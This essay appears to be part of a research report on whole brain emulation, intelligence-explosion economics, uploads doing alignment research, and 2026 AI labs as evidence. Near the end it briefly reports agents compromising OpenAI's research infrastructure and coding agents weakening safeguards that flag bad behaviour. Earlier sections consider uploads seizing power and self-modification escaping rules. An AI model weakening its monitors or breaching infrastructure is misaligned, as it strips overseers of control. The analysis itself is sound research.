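Nobody has measured *a* for emulation software, because no human upload exists. The closest evidence comes from AI, where researchers have estimated how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research behind it doubles. Davidson and Houlden call this number *r*. It plays the same role as *a*, and progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. An estimate based on past growth in the number of researchers already reflects researchers getting in one another's way, so multiplying it by 0.6 would count that effect twice.

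Their median estimate is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They begin with a measurement and then adjust it five times.

| What the estimate takes into account | Value of r |
|---|---|
| The efficiency of training computer vision systems | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers can improve a model after its main training | 4 |
| The supply of computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
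| Researchers no longer have ever-larger machines to invent methods for | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first value is close to a direct measurement. The adjustments are reasonable, but several are educated guesses. They raise the estimate to 4 and then lower it to 1.2, which is not far above the level at which progress stops accelerating.

Both upward adjustments are for AI becoming more capable, so they wouldn't apply to a project that only makes its uploads cheaper to run. Without them, the same calculation gives about 0.6 before the last adjustment and 0.4 after it. Applying figures from AI to brain emulation this way is crude, and the savings from leaving out unnecessary detail could well be larger. But the result suggests that making uploads cheaper to run might not sustain an explosion by itself, and that the project would also have to make its engineers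 better at research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this distinction into the model. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of computing, and capability is the share of research tasks that it can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because large numbers of a weaker researcher can't always replace a stronger one. In Tadepalli's example, no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The return on each must exceed 1, and the estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. After allowing for uncertainty in the data, Tadepalli finds an explosion in 49% of simulations.

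Present-day AI can't do some research tasks, so the people who have to do them become the bottleneck. But a faithful upload of an engineer could do any mental task the engineer could, so the efficiency condition would matter most. The estimate of 1.07 is almost exactly on the borderline, with an uncertainty range of 0.45 to 2.52. As in the Radford example, making more copies may not help if none of the people scanned is good enough to solve a problem.

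In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on a standard index of capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the recent figure at about 9%, below that threshold, but think it is rising. They also point out that acceleration can be temporary, because returns change as one input or another becomes scarce.

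All estimates of this kind may be too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that researchers made their software discoveries while computing power was growing rapidly, and some discoveries may have depended on that growth. Shulman's equation holds hardware fixed, so the same research might achieve less. But researchers short of computing power could learn to get more from small experiments, or choose methods that need fewer experiments.

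On this evidence, *a* could be above or below 1. Shulman's scenario requires it to be above 1, or close to 1 with a great deal of hardware. Hanson's forecast of early gains followed by slower progress fits a value that starts high and falls.

### Where the hardware would come from

Shulman thinks a government could give the project a large share of the country's data centres. Because an upload would cost less than a highly paid worker, he says, the project could immediately run "many millions" of copies at normal speed. But the low cost of one upload doesn't show that the project could afford millions. At $50 an hour, running a million uploads around the clock for a year would cost about $440 billion. At $5 an hour, it would cost $44 billion, which a large country could afford in an emergency. A private project with $1 billion a year to spend could run about 23,000 uploads at the lower price,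 which is many more than a few thousand engineers but far fewer than millions.

Shulman expects that if a private firm reached this point first, a government would seize the technology as soon as it found out. The firm might therefore hide what it had. Its uploads could write music, books and computer games for sale under another company's name, and the firm could spend the profits on making the uploads cheaper. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and executives, prove what it could do by producing a long original text almost instantly, and offer them a share of the rewards or blackmail them for time on their computers.

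It is hard to believe that the project could stay secret. The economist James Miller, in his own post on the debate, expected the first upload to be slow and very expensive. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion of hardware for a thousand hours, which might be enough to prove that an upload worked, even if it took ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Rich people and firms would pay for this just to be first. Everyone would then expect cheap uploads within their lifetimes, and governments would probably spend trillions on the race. In that case, no firm could build a large workforce of uploads before the rest of the world knew that uploads were possible. Governments would be more likely to back a project, but it would also be more likely that several would back rival ones.

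### Why the firm might not sell first

Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion". He argued that profits make a firm rich, but no better than other rich firms at finding new ways to make money. When Yudkowsky answered that the leading firm would get the cheapest researchers, Hanson told him to look up opportunity cost. If an upload costs $5 an hour to run but could earn $50, a firm that uses it for research gives up $50 an hour in sales. By this reasoning, its research costs as much as that of a rival who pays an engineer $50 an hour.

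That is right only if the firm could have sold the upload's time. Hanson himself expects customers and regulators to take months or years to accept uploads. Until then, using an upload for research costs the firm little more than the $5 for its computer, so each dollar buys the firm nearly ten times as much research as it buys a rival. Even after sales begin, offering a million copies of the same engineer would drive down the price of that engineer's work. The advantage would be greatest at the start, which is when Shulman's argument depends on it, and would fade once rivals had cheap uploads too.

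Miller also objected that if a rival could expect large profits in the end, investors would lend it the money to catch up, so the leader's ability to fund its own research wouldn't put it ahead. Shulman answered that investors lend only if they believe they will be repaid, and they might doubt it here. A government might seize the project, or the project might succeed so completely that no court could make it pay.

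Selling would also spread knowledge of the design, though Hanson expects leaks to keep any lead short even without sales. Shulman replied that companies often keep technical secrets for months, and that armies have kept them for much longer when their people supported the cause. A team copied from a few loyal engineers would have fewer people who might want to leak. Hanson was unconvinced, pointing out that twins fight and ideological groups split into factions.

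### Copies that accept deletion

Two years later, Shulman described how copies might stay united. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), a "superorganism" is a group of related uploads whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims, which in practice mostly means letting the group delete them.

Shulman expects such groups to be much more productive. Whenever a short job comes up, the group can copy an upload saved when it was most alert, then delete the copy when the job is done. He thinks this could make uploads several times as productive at tasks that take less than an hour or so. The group can also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, or alter their brain models, and keep only those that do best. This is much like Mennen's search, except that the copies have agreed to be discarded if they do worse. That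 willingness makes the group cheaper to run, and it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making the group smarter.

Regular deletion is meant to protect the group's values too. Examiners can test one saved copy as thoroughly as they like, because every new copy starts from the same state. If the group replaces each copy before it has changed much, none has time to become disloyal.

The project would need only a few people with unusual views about survival. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. An upload faces a slightly different question, because it would have to accept that a copy made from the same original can carry on in its place. But Shulman suggests that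 a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to do so many times over if other copies could take up her life's projects.

Returning engineers to an earlier saved state helps keep them loyal, but an engineer who goes back to last month's state loses a month of learning. Notes would help, but a copy that lives for a week and spends its first day reading them loses a seventh of its time, and the notes get longer as the research goes on. The growth equation assumes that the workforce can use everything in s. A project that let its best engineers live longer would make better use of what it knew, but would have to accept more change in their values.

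In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that if one central upload sends out short-lived copies, each copy adapts to its own job, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. The upload that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He also doubts that the benefits of shared values outweigh the drawbacks. People with identical values can still coordinate badly, and in both species and human organisations, loyalty is much weaker on a large scale than on a small one.

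Hanson argues that property rights and contracts would bring most of the same benefits more easily. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy's life would end when it could no longer support itself. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough, and they didn't need to share their neighbours' values to accept property rules.

Shulman gives a good reply in one of his 2008 posts. He imagines millions of copies of a programmer, Alice, who are all experts in one programming language and run in the same data centre. A new language replaces theirs, and the owner can hire copies of Bob for less. Every Alice faces deletion at about the same time and for the same reason, so they could easily organise, unlike farmers, who usually went hungry separately. Other uploads who expected the same treatment might join them. Shulman says that if owners could make the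 Alices obedient enough to accept deletion, a government or firm could use equally obedient uploads to take over the world.

The engineering project needs much less than that. Hanson accepts that firms will often use many copies of the same highly trained upload, and that these copies will agree with each other somewhat more easily. That may be enough to keep a team of a few thousand engineers working on the emulation for a year or two, even if larger groups stop cooperating.

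Competition would still make it harder for each team to be careful. Once wages are close to the cost of hardware, a group that falls slightly behind may be unable to pay for its computers. Shulman warns that such groups would adopt changes that raised productivity even at some risk of insanity or altered values. He suggests that the groups set up joint inspection teams, with copies from every side, and regularly return the inspectors to their saved states so that they couldn't carry secrets home. This would work best before anyone had made risky changes, because a saved copy keeps whatever values it had when it was saved.

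## Uploads kept unmodified to do safety research

Shulman feared that competing groups of uploads would adopt risky changes to their own minds. He and Anna Salamon also worked on a plan in which uploads would instead stay human and use their speed and numbers for alignment research, which aims to build AI whose goals match what people want. They would enhance themselves only after doing this research, if at all.

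### An unstable stage that might buy time

In a talk on this joint work, Salamon gives several reasons emulation wouldn't last. If human researchers can design AGI, the same researchers running faster can design it sooner, so emulation ends either in AGI or in a permanent halt to research. Uploads could also improve the brain as evolution did, by trying variations in their biology or education, even though she compares the brain to "spaghetti code" that nobody wrote to be improved. Once one variation worked, they could copy it onto all their hardware. A group of copies might also seize power, or competition might eliminate values that don't help anyone win.

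Salamon names four lasting outcomes: extinction, totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion, and an uncontrolled one. She thinks a period of emulation probably improves the odds of a good outcome, but doesn't expect it to remove the danger. AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* summarises a related point from Bostrom, that even if uploads come first, a second risky transition follows because AI designed from scratch will be more efficient. Restraint would have to last until somebody had made that second transition safe.

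An abstract by Salamon, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, describes three ways in which uploads might help:

- Psychologists already know a lot about people, so a project could choose whom to upload, and design institutions that give uploads good incentives, before it scanned anyone.
- Uploads could run fast and in many copies, which would make it easier to keep watch over later and less human AI.
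- Fast uploads would have more time to think for each unit of computing power. This would favour working out a theory of AI over building it by brute force.

The last one is the most doubtful, because it includes the computers that uploads would experiment on but not the ones they run on. A project with enough hardware to run a thousand fast uploads, or anyone who took over the project, could use that hardware for brute-force AI research.

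Salamon estimates the time available from the nuclear arms race, in which the United States was four years ahead of the next country. If the leading project had the same lead and ran its uploads at 1,000 times human speed, it would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures before its rival caught up. A shorter lead or slower uploads would leave much less time. Hanson expects the leader to be no more than about a year ahead. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a sceptical forum post, puts the top speed at about five times human speed, because thousands of processors would need to exchange signals at every tiny step of the model.

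| Lead over the nearest rival | At 5 times | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.25 years | 25 years | 250 years |
| 1 year | 5 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| 4 years | 20 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |

Running many uploads might not make up for their low speed. By the same post's central estimate, each upload would need 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour. At that rate, 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027 could run about fifty uploads, which at five times human speed would do the work of roughly 250 people. Uploads are unlikely to arrive by then, and later hardware should be better. But the thousands of years in Salamon's example would require both a long lead and a very large supply of computing power.

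### Dalrymple's proposal

In May 2023, about thirty researchers met near Oxford to discuss whether emulation could arrive early enough to make AI safer. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the meeting's report, says this would work only if AGI didn't come extremely soon, a concerted effort could speed up emulation a lot, and the hurry didn't create other dangers.

The speakers' timelines didn't fit together well. Robert McIntyre, who runs the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human within five years. Lisa Thiergart, an alignment researcher, had just shortened her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, presented a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited money. If Thiergart was right, those uploads could arrive more than a decade after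 dangerous AI.

Later that year Dalrymple discussed the plan with Thiergart, Anders Sandberg and the forum user jacobjacob in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023). His argument about what to scan starts from how quickly people react. Single neurons must respond even more quickly, and in so short a time chemicals can diffuse only across the narrow gap at a synapse. The rest of the process must therefore be electrical, and voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes. He concluded that a model needs the membranes and synapses but can leave out most other things in the cell.

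Their shapes aren't enough. Proteins in the membrane turn chemical signals into electrical ones, and Dalrymple would bet that at least dozens of kinds behave very differently, so the scan must show how much of each protein there is at each place. He would expand the tissue and give every protein its own fluorescent barcode. This might involve washing out one set of labels and adding the next, or joining several dyes into a single multicoloured label. He was about 70% confident that membrane proteins would be a blocker, and thought that if the plan failed, the most likely reason would be that nobody could barcode enough of them.

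Dalrymple calculated that imaging a whole brain this way in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. X-rays could do the job with about $3 billion of equipment if the size and shape of a cell's synapses turned out to predict their proteins. But to find out whether they do, researchers would have to barcode the proteins in samples from every brain area, so the X-ray method doesn't avoid the blocker.

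Another participant worried more about the cycle of scanning tissue, running a model, finding a mismatch and working out which step had caused it. Dalrymple suggested practising on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid's activity, then slice and scan the organoid and check whether the resulting model behaved the same way. None of the participants knew of anyone trying to upload one.

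Later estimates have not brought the date forward. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report on the field with Zanichelli, guesses that the first human emulation might come in the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, with an error of 20 to 50 years. AI could speed this up, but that AI would exist before the uploads. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that even a superintelligent AI would need at least six months to produce an upload, and more likely over a year, because laboratory neurons take months to mature and somebody would have to test the method on mice.

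Dalrymple wrote in the comments that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He thought they might still be useful if people could divide a hard problem into pieces short enough to work on without remembering the others, but he was very uncertain whether this is possible. He was no longer pursuing uploads, partly because he didn't think they would save the world even if someone solved the memory problem.

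### Whether extra time would be enough

Running uploaded researchers faster would give them more time, and copying them would add more researchers, but one commenter on the dialogue thought neither would be enough. The commenter guessed that, given a hundred years, a community of unenhanced alignment researchers would settle on a plausible-sounding plan that didn't work, and the resulting AI would kill everyone. The commenter still favoured uploading because it should make upgrades possible. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* similarly assumes that a helpful upload would first raise its own intelligence and then find some way to stop dangerous AI.

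Others disagreed. One thought a hundred years would probably be enough if the problem could be solved at all. Another asked whether the answer would change if the researchers were the most careful tenth of the field, and why they would have to build anything at the end of the hundred years.

The case for unmodified uploads is strongest if people can check solutions to the alignment problem, and nobody has shown that they can. Mathematicians can check a proof even if it takes a century to find, so more time is nearly always useful to them. But if nobody can distinguish a sound plan for controlling superintelligence from a merely convincing one, more time will produce plans that are more convincing but not necessarily sound. Copies of one researcher would be especially likely to be convinced by the same mistakes.

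### Two proposals from 2025

Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) starts from the idea that a faster copy of someone is the clearest example of a mind that could share the goals of a less capable one. Wyeth is confident that a typical upload would care at least a little about the person it came from, and thinks some uploads would be almost perfectly loyal. Wyeth would train a model to imitate a person's actions, with the help of brain recordings, instead of scanning the brain. The result would be an emulation in this report's sense only if the training reproduced the brain processes that cause the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

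Wyeth thinks that whether uploads can remain unmodified depends on what rivals do. If governments paused the more dangerous kinds of AI research, uploads could stay as they were and do alignment research perhaps 100 times faster. Without a pause, uploads would have to work out how to improve themselves, because they would use computers less efficiently than other AI. Wyeth thinks this would be very hard, though it would at least begin with a mind whose goals people understood.

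Knight Lee's *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* (2025) proposes simulating a nervous system as it develops from an embryo, instead of scanning a brain. Chemistry simulations would be used to train models of proteins, which would lead to models of cells and eventually of a whole brain. Lee calls the idea very speculative and thinks it could succeed only during a long pause in the development of superintelligence.

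Replying to a critic, Lee sets out rules for how uploads could change themselves. At first they would make no changes and would work like ordinary researchers on AI alignment or on how to keep smarter versions of themselves safe. Later, one volunteer would become slightly smarter while the others monitored her. She might have to describe her ideal world in detail, perhaps under a reliable lie detector, which nobody has yet built.

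This order has an advantage over Mennen's search, since most of the minds judging each change would not have undergone that change themselves. But Lee's simulated people wouldn't be copies of anyone, so nobody could choose them for their track record. Someone would also have to raise them, and a bad simulated childhood could do as much harm as a bad modification.

### Why an upload might hold back

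An upload working on alignment has an unusually good reason not to modify its own mind. It is trying to learn how to build a mind that is smarter than its builder and still wants what the builder wants. Enhancing itself without losing its values is a version of the same problem. It can't know whether the enhancement is safe until it has made progress on the research, so a careful upload would do the research first. This reverses the usual argument for enhancing first, unless the research is too difficult for an unenhanced mind.

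Salamon warns that brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them, and many uploads would presumably dislike that prospect. Wyeth suggests a more personal reason to avoid modification, which is that people's values are often about themselves. Wyeth wants to spend the next ten thousand years personally solving mathematical problems, not just to have somebody solve them. Someone with that wish would lose something if enhancement replaced them with a cleverer but different person. But they might also want to be a better mathematician, which could tempt them to try enhancement.

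Wyeth would upload more than ten people early on, chosen partly for their skill in philosophy, and would rely on the decent ones to band together against any who turned out badly. A critic replied that such a group wouldn't represent humanity. For example, people skilled in philosophy are more likely to be atheists, so religious people might well object to giving the group so much power.

The scan kills the volunteer, which further narrows the choice of whom to upload. One commenter on Dalrymple's plan expected only very unusual people to agree to this, some of them dangerous fanatics. Others pointed out that sane people have climbed mountains and gone to war at terrible odds, and that somebody with weeks to live has little to lose. Recruiting terminally ill people is probably the best answer, since it doesn't select for recklessness. But the pool would be very small, because the project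 needs people who are dying, trustworthy and good at alignment research.

Some risk may remain even if the people to upload are chosen carefully. If each of twenty people had a 2% chance of eventually breaking an agreement not to enhance themselves, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would break it would be about 33%. Uploading more people adds members who could notice a violation, but it also increases the chance that someone commits one.

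**Agreeing on rules.** A rule against self-enhancement needs a boundary, and Wyeth's is fairly clear for software tools. Uploads may write tools that work for reasons they understand, but should be wary of relying on huge machine-learning systems that nobody understands. For changes to the mind itself, Wyeth imagines a code that forbids reckless modifications, but someone would still have to decide which modifications are reckless in hard cases.

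Biological regulators would struggle to enforce any such code. At a speed-up of 1,000, a monthly inspection would come once every 83 years of the uploads' subjective time. The inspectors would have to be uploads too, bound by the same rules and subject to the same temptations.

The rules could also be unjust. Bradley and Saad argue that aligning minds that deserve moral consideration, including emulations, can conflict with treating them well. Forbidding people for centuries of subjective time to alter their own minds is a serious restriction, even if they once agreed to it. One of Wyeth's critics feared much worse treatment, because owners could abuse uploads on private servers without anyone knowing. Governments have some reason to respect their citizens' rights because citizens can rise up, but uploads on somebody else's computer can't. Wyeth answered that early uploads could shape the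 laws and culture, but that would work only if they had influence before the abuse began.

### What would wear restraint down

Another of Wyeth's critics asked which of two rivals would win. Corporation A uses only faithful uploads, while Corporation B builds minds that hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven, grasp advanced mathematics instinctively, and can split into several selves and rejoin. Wyeth thought A still could win. For example, regulators might shut B down, or uploads might learn to improve themselves while keeping their values, with almost no loss of performance. A modest early advantage would then be enough for careful companies to control most of the resources over time. But uploads that improve themselves are no longer unmodified, and shutting B down would require a government willing and able to do it.

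A project could abandon its rule through a series of small changes, even without a rival as extreme as B. Refusing a seemingly harmless change that makes uploads 2% more productive would look fussy, but 35 such changes would double their productivity, and the uploads could no longer be called unmodified. The first changes might be repairs. If early uploads can't form memories, engineers will have to fix that before the uploads are much use as researchers, and in doing so they will learn something about how to build a better memory. One of Lee's critics compared the promise not to self-modify to old proposals for keeping AI off the internet, which people dropped because the connection was so valuable.

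Uploads would also change without anybody editing them. At a speed-up of 1,000, ten subjective years pass in less than four days. Two copies that separate for a week would each live through 19 years, and may no longer agree about a rule that their original accepted. A commenter told Wyeth that people's values shift noticeably within ten years, and that their later approval of the change is mostly circular, because they judge it by their new values. Wyeth thought adult values were more stable and that people usually endorse how they have grown. Both could be right about most people, but a rule against self-enhancement can fail even if only a few copies change their minds. In the post itself, Wyeth accepts that an upload would drift from its original over time and would have to keep studying the original to stay loyal.

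Regular meetings would slow this drift but also slow the work. Running copies more slowly would also help, because they would have less time to diverge between outside decisions.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, favour slower uploads for a related reason. They conclude that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while processors were still slow, because its effects would arrive gradually. This is hard to combine with Salamon's plan, because the slow processors that give society time to adapt would also deny uploads the thousands of subjective years they were supposed to spend on safety.

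They also conclude, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more people would then be among the first to be emulated. That would make it harder for copies of one person to dominate, but also harder to choose each person carefully. Limited knowledge of neuroscience would also help keep uploads unmodified, since they can't easily make improvements that nobody understands.

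Much of their argument depends on computer security. Emulation looks fairly safe if owners can protect their computing power, and publishing the software openly would make it safer. But if thieves can easily take over computers, emulation could destabilise relations between countries, and openness might make matters worse. Any rule against self-enhancement also depends on security, because a group could keep its promise while somebody else ran a stolen copy of one of its members and altered it. Openness works against Salamon's plan even if computers are secure, because a project that publishes its methods gives up the lead that was meant to give it time.

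A pause on other AI research would remove much of the pressure from rivals, and both 2025 proposals rely on one. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* also finds the case for emulation strongest under a global moratorium, and gives a rough guess of about 1% for the chance of a moratorium in which uploads would be useful. But if a pause lasted for many decades, biological researchers would have plenty of time to work on alignment themselves. Fast uploads would be most valuable during a short pause, which might well end before anyone had made an upload.

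## AI laboratories in 2026 as a test of the argument

AI companies already own digital workers that do some research. These workers are agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as writing a program, running it and correcting its mistakes. A company can run as many copies as its computers will hold. Nobody can observe what an upload's owner does with it, but the tasks a company gives its agents are indirect evidence of what such an owner would choose.

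### What OpenAI's agents can do

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A second *Research acceleration* (2026) report followed in November. The table compares the two reports' spending and labour figures and adds success rates from the second. The later figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

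| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help on tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success without help on tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Eight-hour days of agent work for each researcher's day | 3.1 (August) | 5.7 |
| Daily agent use by the median researcher | Over $600 (August) | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 (August) | $23,000 |

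OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so better delegation could explain some of the higher success rates. The dollar figures value the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so they also rise when researchers switch to more expensive models.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. According to the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

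OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using a scheme that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was code. By August agents were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring, and one team had stopped holding office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the output. People set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

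Some of the people doing that work doubt that they will keep it. According to The Rundown AI, researchers who were asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, credited them to humans. They said AI agents had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' judgment, but one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over them in ideas.

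### Selling and improving at the same time

Hanson expected the first upload firm to start selling as soon as it profitably could, while Shulman expected it to keep its uploads for itself and use them to improve the emulation. OpenAI sells access to its agents and also uses the same kind of agents to build their successors.

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's platform for agents. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. At OpenAI, the median researcher generated over 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal job generated 13 times as much. Output is a poor measure of value, but these figures suggest that use within OpenAI has grown most in AI research.

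If OpenAI's computers are fully booked, this use costs it sales, which is the opportunity cost Hanson described. At $2,400 a day, the median researcher's use comes to about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI accepts that cost, as Shulman predicted an upload firm would, but it hasn't delayed sales until its improvements ran out.

The same systems also do ordinary research. In October OpenAI released solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including geometry, cryptography and complexity. Many came with formal versions that a computer can check. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, so checking took work even in a field that needs no laboratory. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced models.

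Each generation of models helps to build the next and does other work in the meantime, which does not look like a period of preparation followed by a period of research. An owner of uploads could do the same, because copies can work on different things at once. The choice between enhancing first and starting work immediately is sharpest for a single upload that can do only one thing at a time.

An owner's priorities can also change quickly. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's effort on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributes this partly to the incident and partly to hiring and transfers. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*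 (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist has also called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Restricting one kind of work may mostly shift computing power to other kinds. In August, OpenAI tightened security around Astra after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to models of its class fell by 59%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop. A rule that stopped uploads from modifying themselves might likewise lead their owners to run them faster or make more copies.

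### How much faster the research goes

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of whether such work speeds up AI progress. Over 11 weeks, METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined internal test scores and data on computing and staffing at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

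*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning in full.

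*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the overall rate of AI progress requires much more than doubling what researchers get done. AI improves through extra computing power for training and through better methods, and agents mostly help with the methods. If better methods normally supply half of all progress, they have to arrive three times as fast for the total to double, or 2.5 times as fast if they normally supply two-thirds.

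Finding better methods takes both researchers and computers for experiments. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, assumes that the two matter equally, so progress in methods grows with the square root of researchers' speed. She concludes that researchers must be working four to nine times as fast, a range that reflects uncertainty about the size of the acceleration, and perhaps ten times as fast by now, because the easier discoveries have already been made. She compares this to a "time warp bubble" in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

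That description nearly fits an upload, except that the people in the bubble are biological and get their speed from their tools. On the same assumptions, a team of uploads running 1,000 times faster than people would find better methods about 32 times as fast. If methods normally supplied half of all progress, overall progress would be about 16 times as fast. Extending the square-root rule this far is speculative, but it suggests how much of an upload's speed could be wasted waiting for experiments.

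Other evidence makes a tenfold gain look less certain. In a survey, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents. Taken literally, this means sixty people with those agents are worth a hundred without them, a gain of only two-thirds per person. But the question was hypothetical, and some respondents may have imagined falling back on older agents rather than working without any.

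METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial of that difference. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, or about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day by mid-2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

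How much of the acceleration to credit to AI is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting the growth in computing power separately brings AI's share below half. An upload firm would face the same incentive. Its fast researchers would be worth far more with more computers to experiment on, so it might spend its next dollar on computers instead of on smarter researchers.

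METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. It also notes that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" meant doing most of a task under human supervision.

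### Where the comparison fails

Agents work on AI because employees tell them to, so the laboratories provide evidence about what owners want but almost none about what an upload would want. An uploaded chemist might refuse to work on her own brain, or might want to when her owner would rather sell her time. Agents don't always do what their owners intend. OpenAI reported in October, for example, that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour. But that was a failure of control and doesn't show that agents would choose self-improvement if left alone.

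Laboratories also know how to make a better agent. They can train a new model with more computing power or better methods, test it and discard it if it performs poorly. The method is extendible, in Chalmers's term. Nobody has a comparable method for improving an emulated brain, so progress at Anthropic is weak evidence of how quickly uploads could become smarter. It is better evidence of how quickly they could improve AI or make emulation software run on less computing power, since both jobs involve a lot of ordinary programming.

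An agent that helps to train its successor doesn't have to survive the improvement, because the company switches to the new model. An upload that enhances itself presumably wants to keep its memories and values, which rules out many changes that a laboratory would try. Failed versions are also much more serious if each one is a person.

Uploads would have an advantage over the AI agents of 2026, because people still do most of the planning for those agents and sometimes have to step in halfway through a long task. A faithful upload of a good researcher would have that researcher's judgment and could work on a vague problem for months without supervision. A firm with many such uploads would depend less on its biological staff than OpenAI does on its employees.

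### Why AI might come first

Uploads can be the route to superintelligence only if they arrive before other AI does. Critics of that route have long argued that the research needed to make an upload would produce dangerous AI along the way. An attendee at a series of AI workshops reported that everyone there wanted uploads to come first, but nobody could see how to get them without getting neuromorphic AI sooner.

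Gwern asks what people would do with the expensive brain data during the decades between scanning an insect and scanning a whole person. They would probably train neural networks on it. A language model learns a great deal about the world by predicting human-written text, and a network trained to reproduce the activity or connections of human brains might similarly learn how people think. By 2020 researchers could use recordings of brain activity to reconstruct pictures that people had seen. Training on brain data could use incomplete data from many brains, whereas an upload needs nearly all the data from one, so the training would become useful years or decades earlier.

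A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum turns this into a case against emulation research in general. The argument is about "partial brain emulations", meaning any model, tool or piece of knowledge that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of one neuron. A project whose partial emulations are weak is still far from an upload, but if they are powerful, AI developers will probably use them to build something that isn't human. The writer therefore thinks that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that most projects that made progress would stop in that range.

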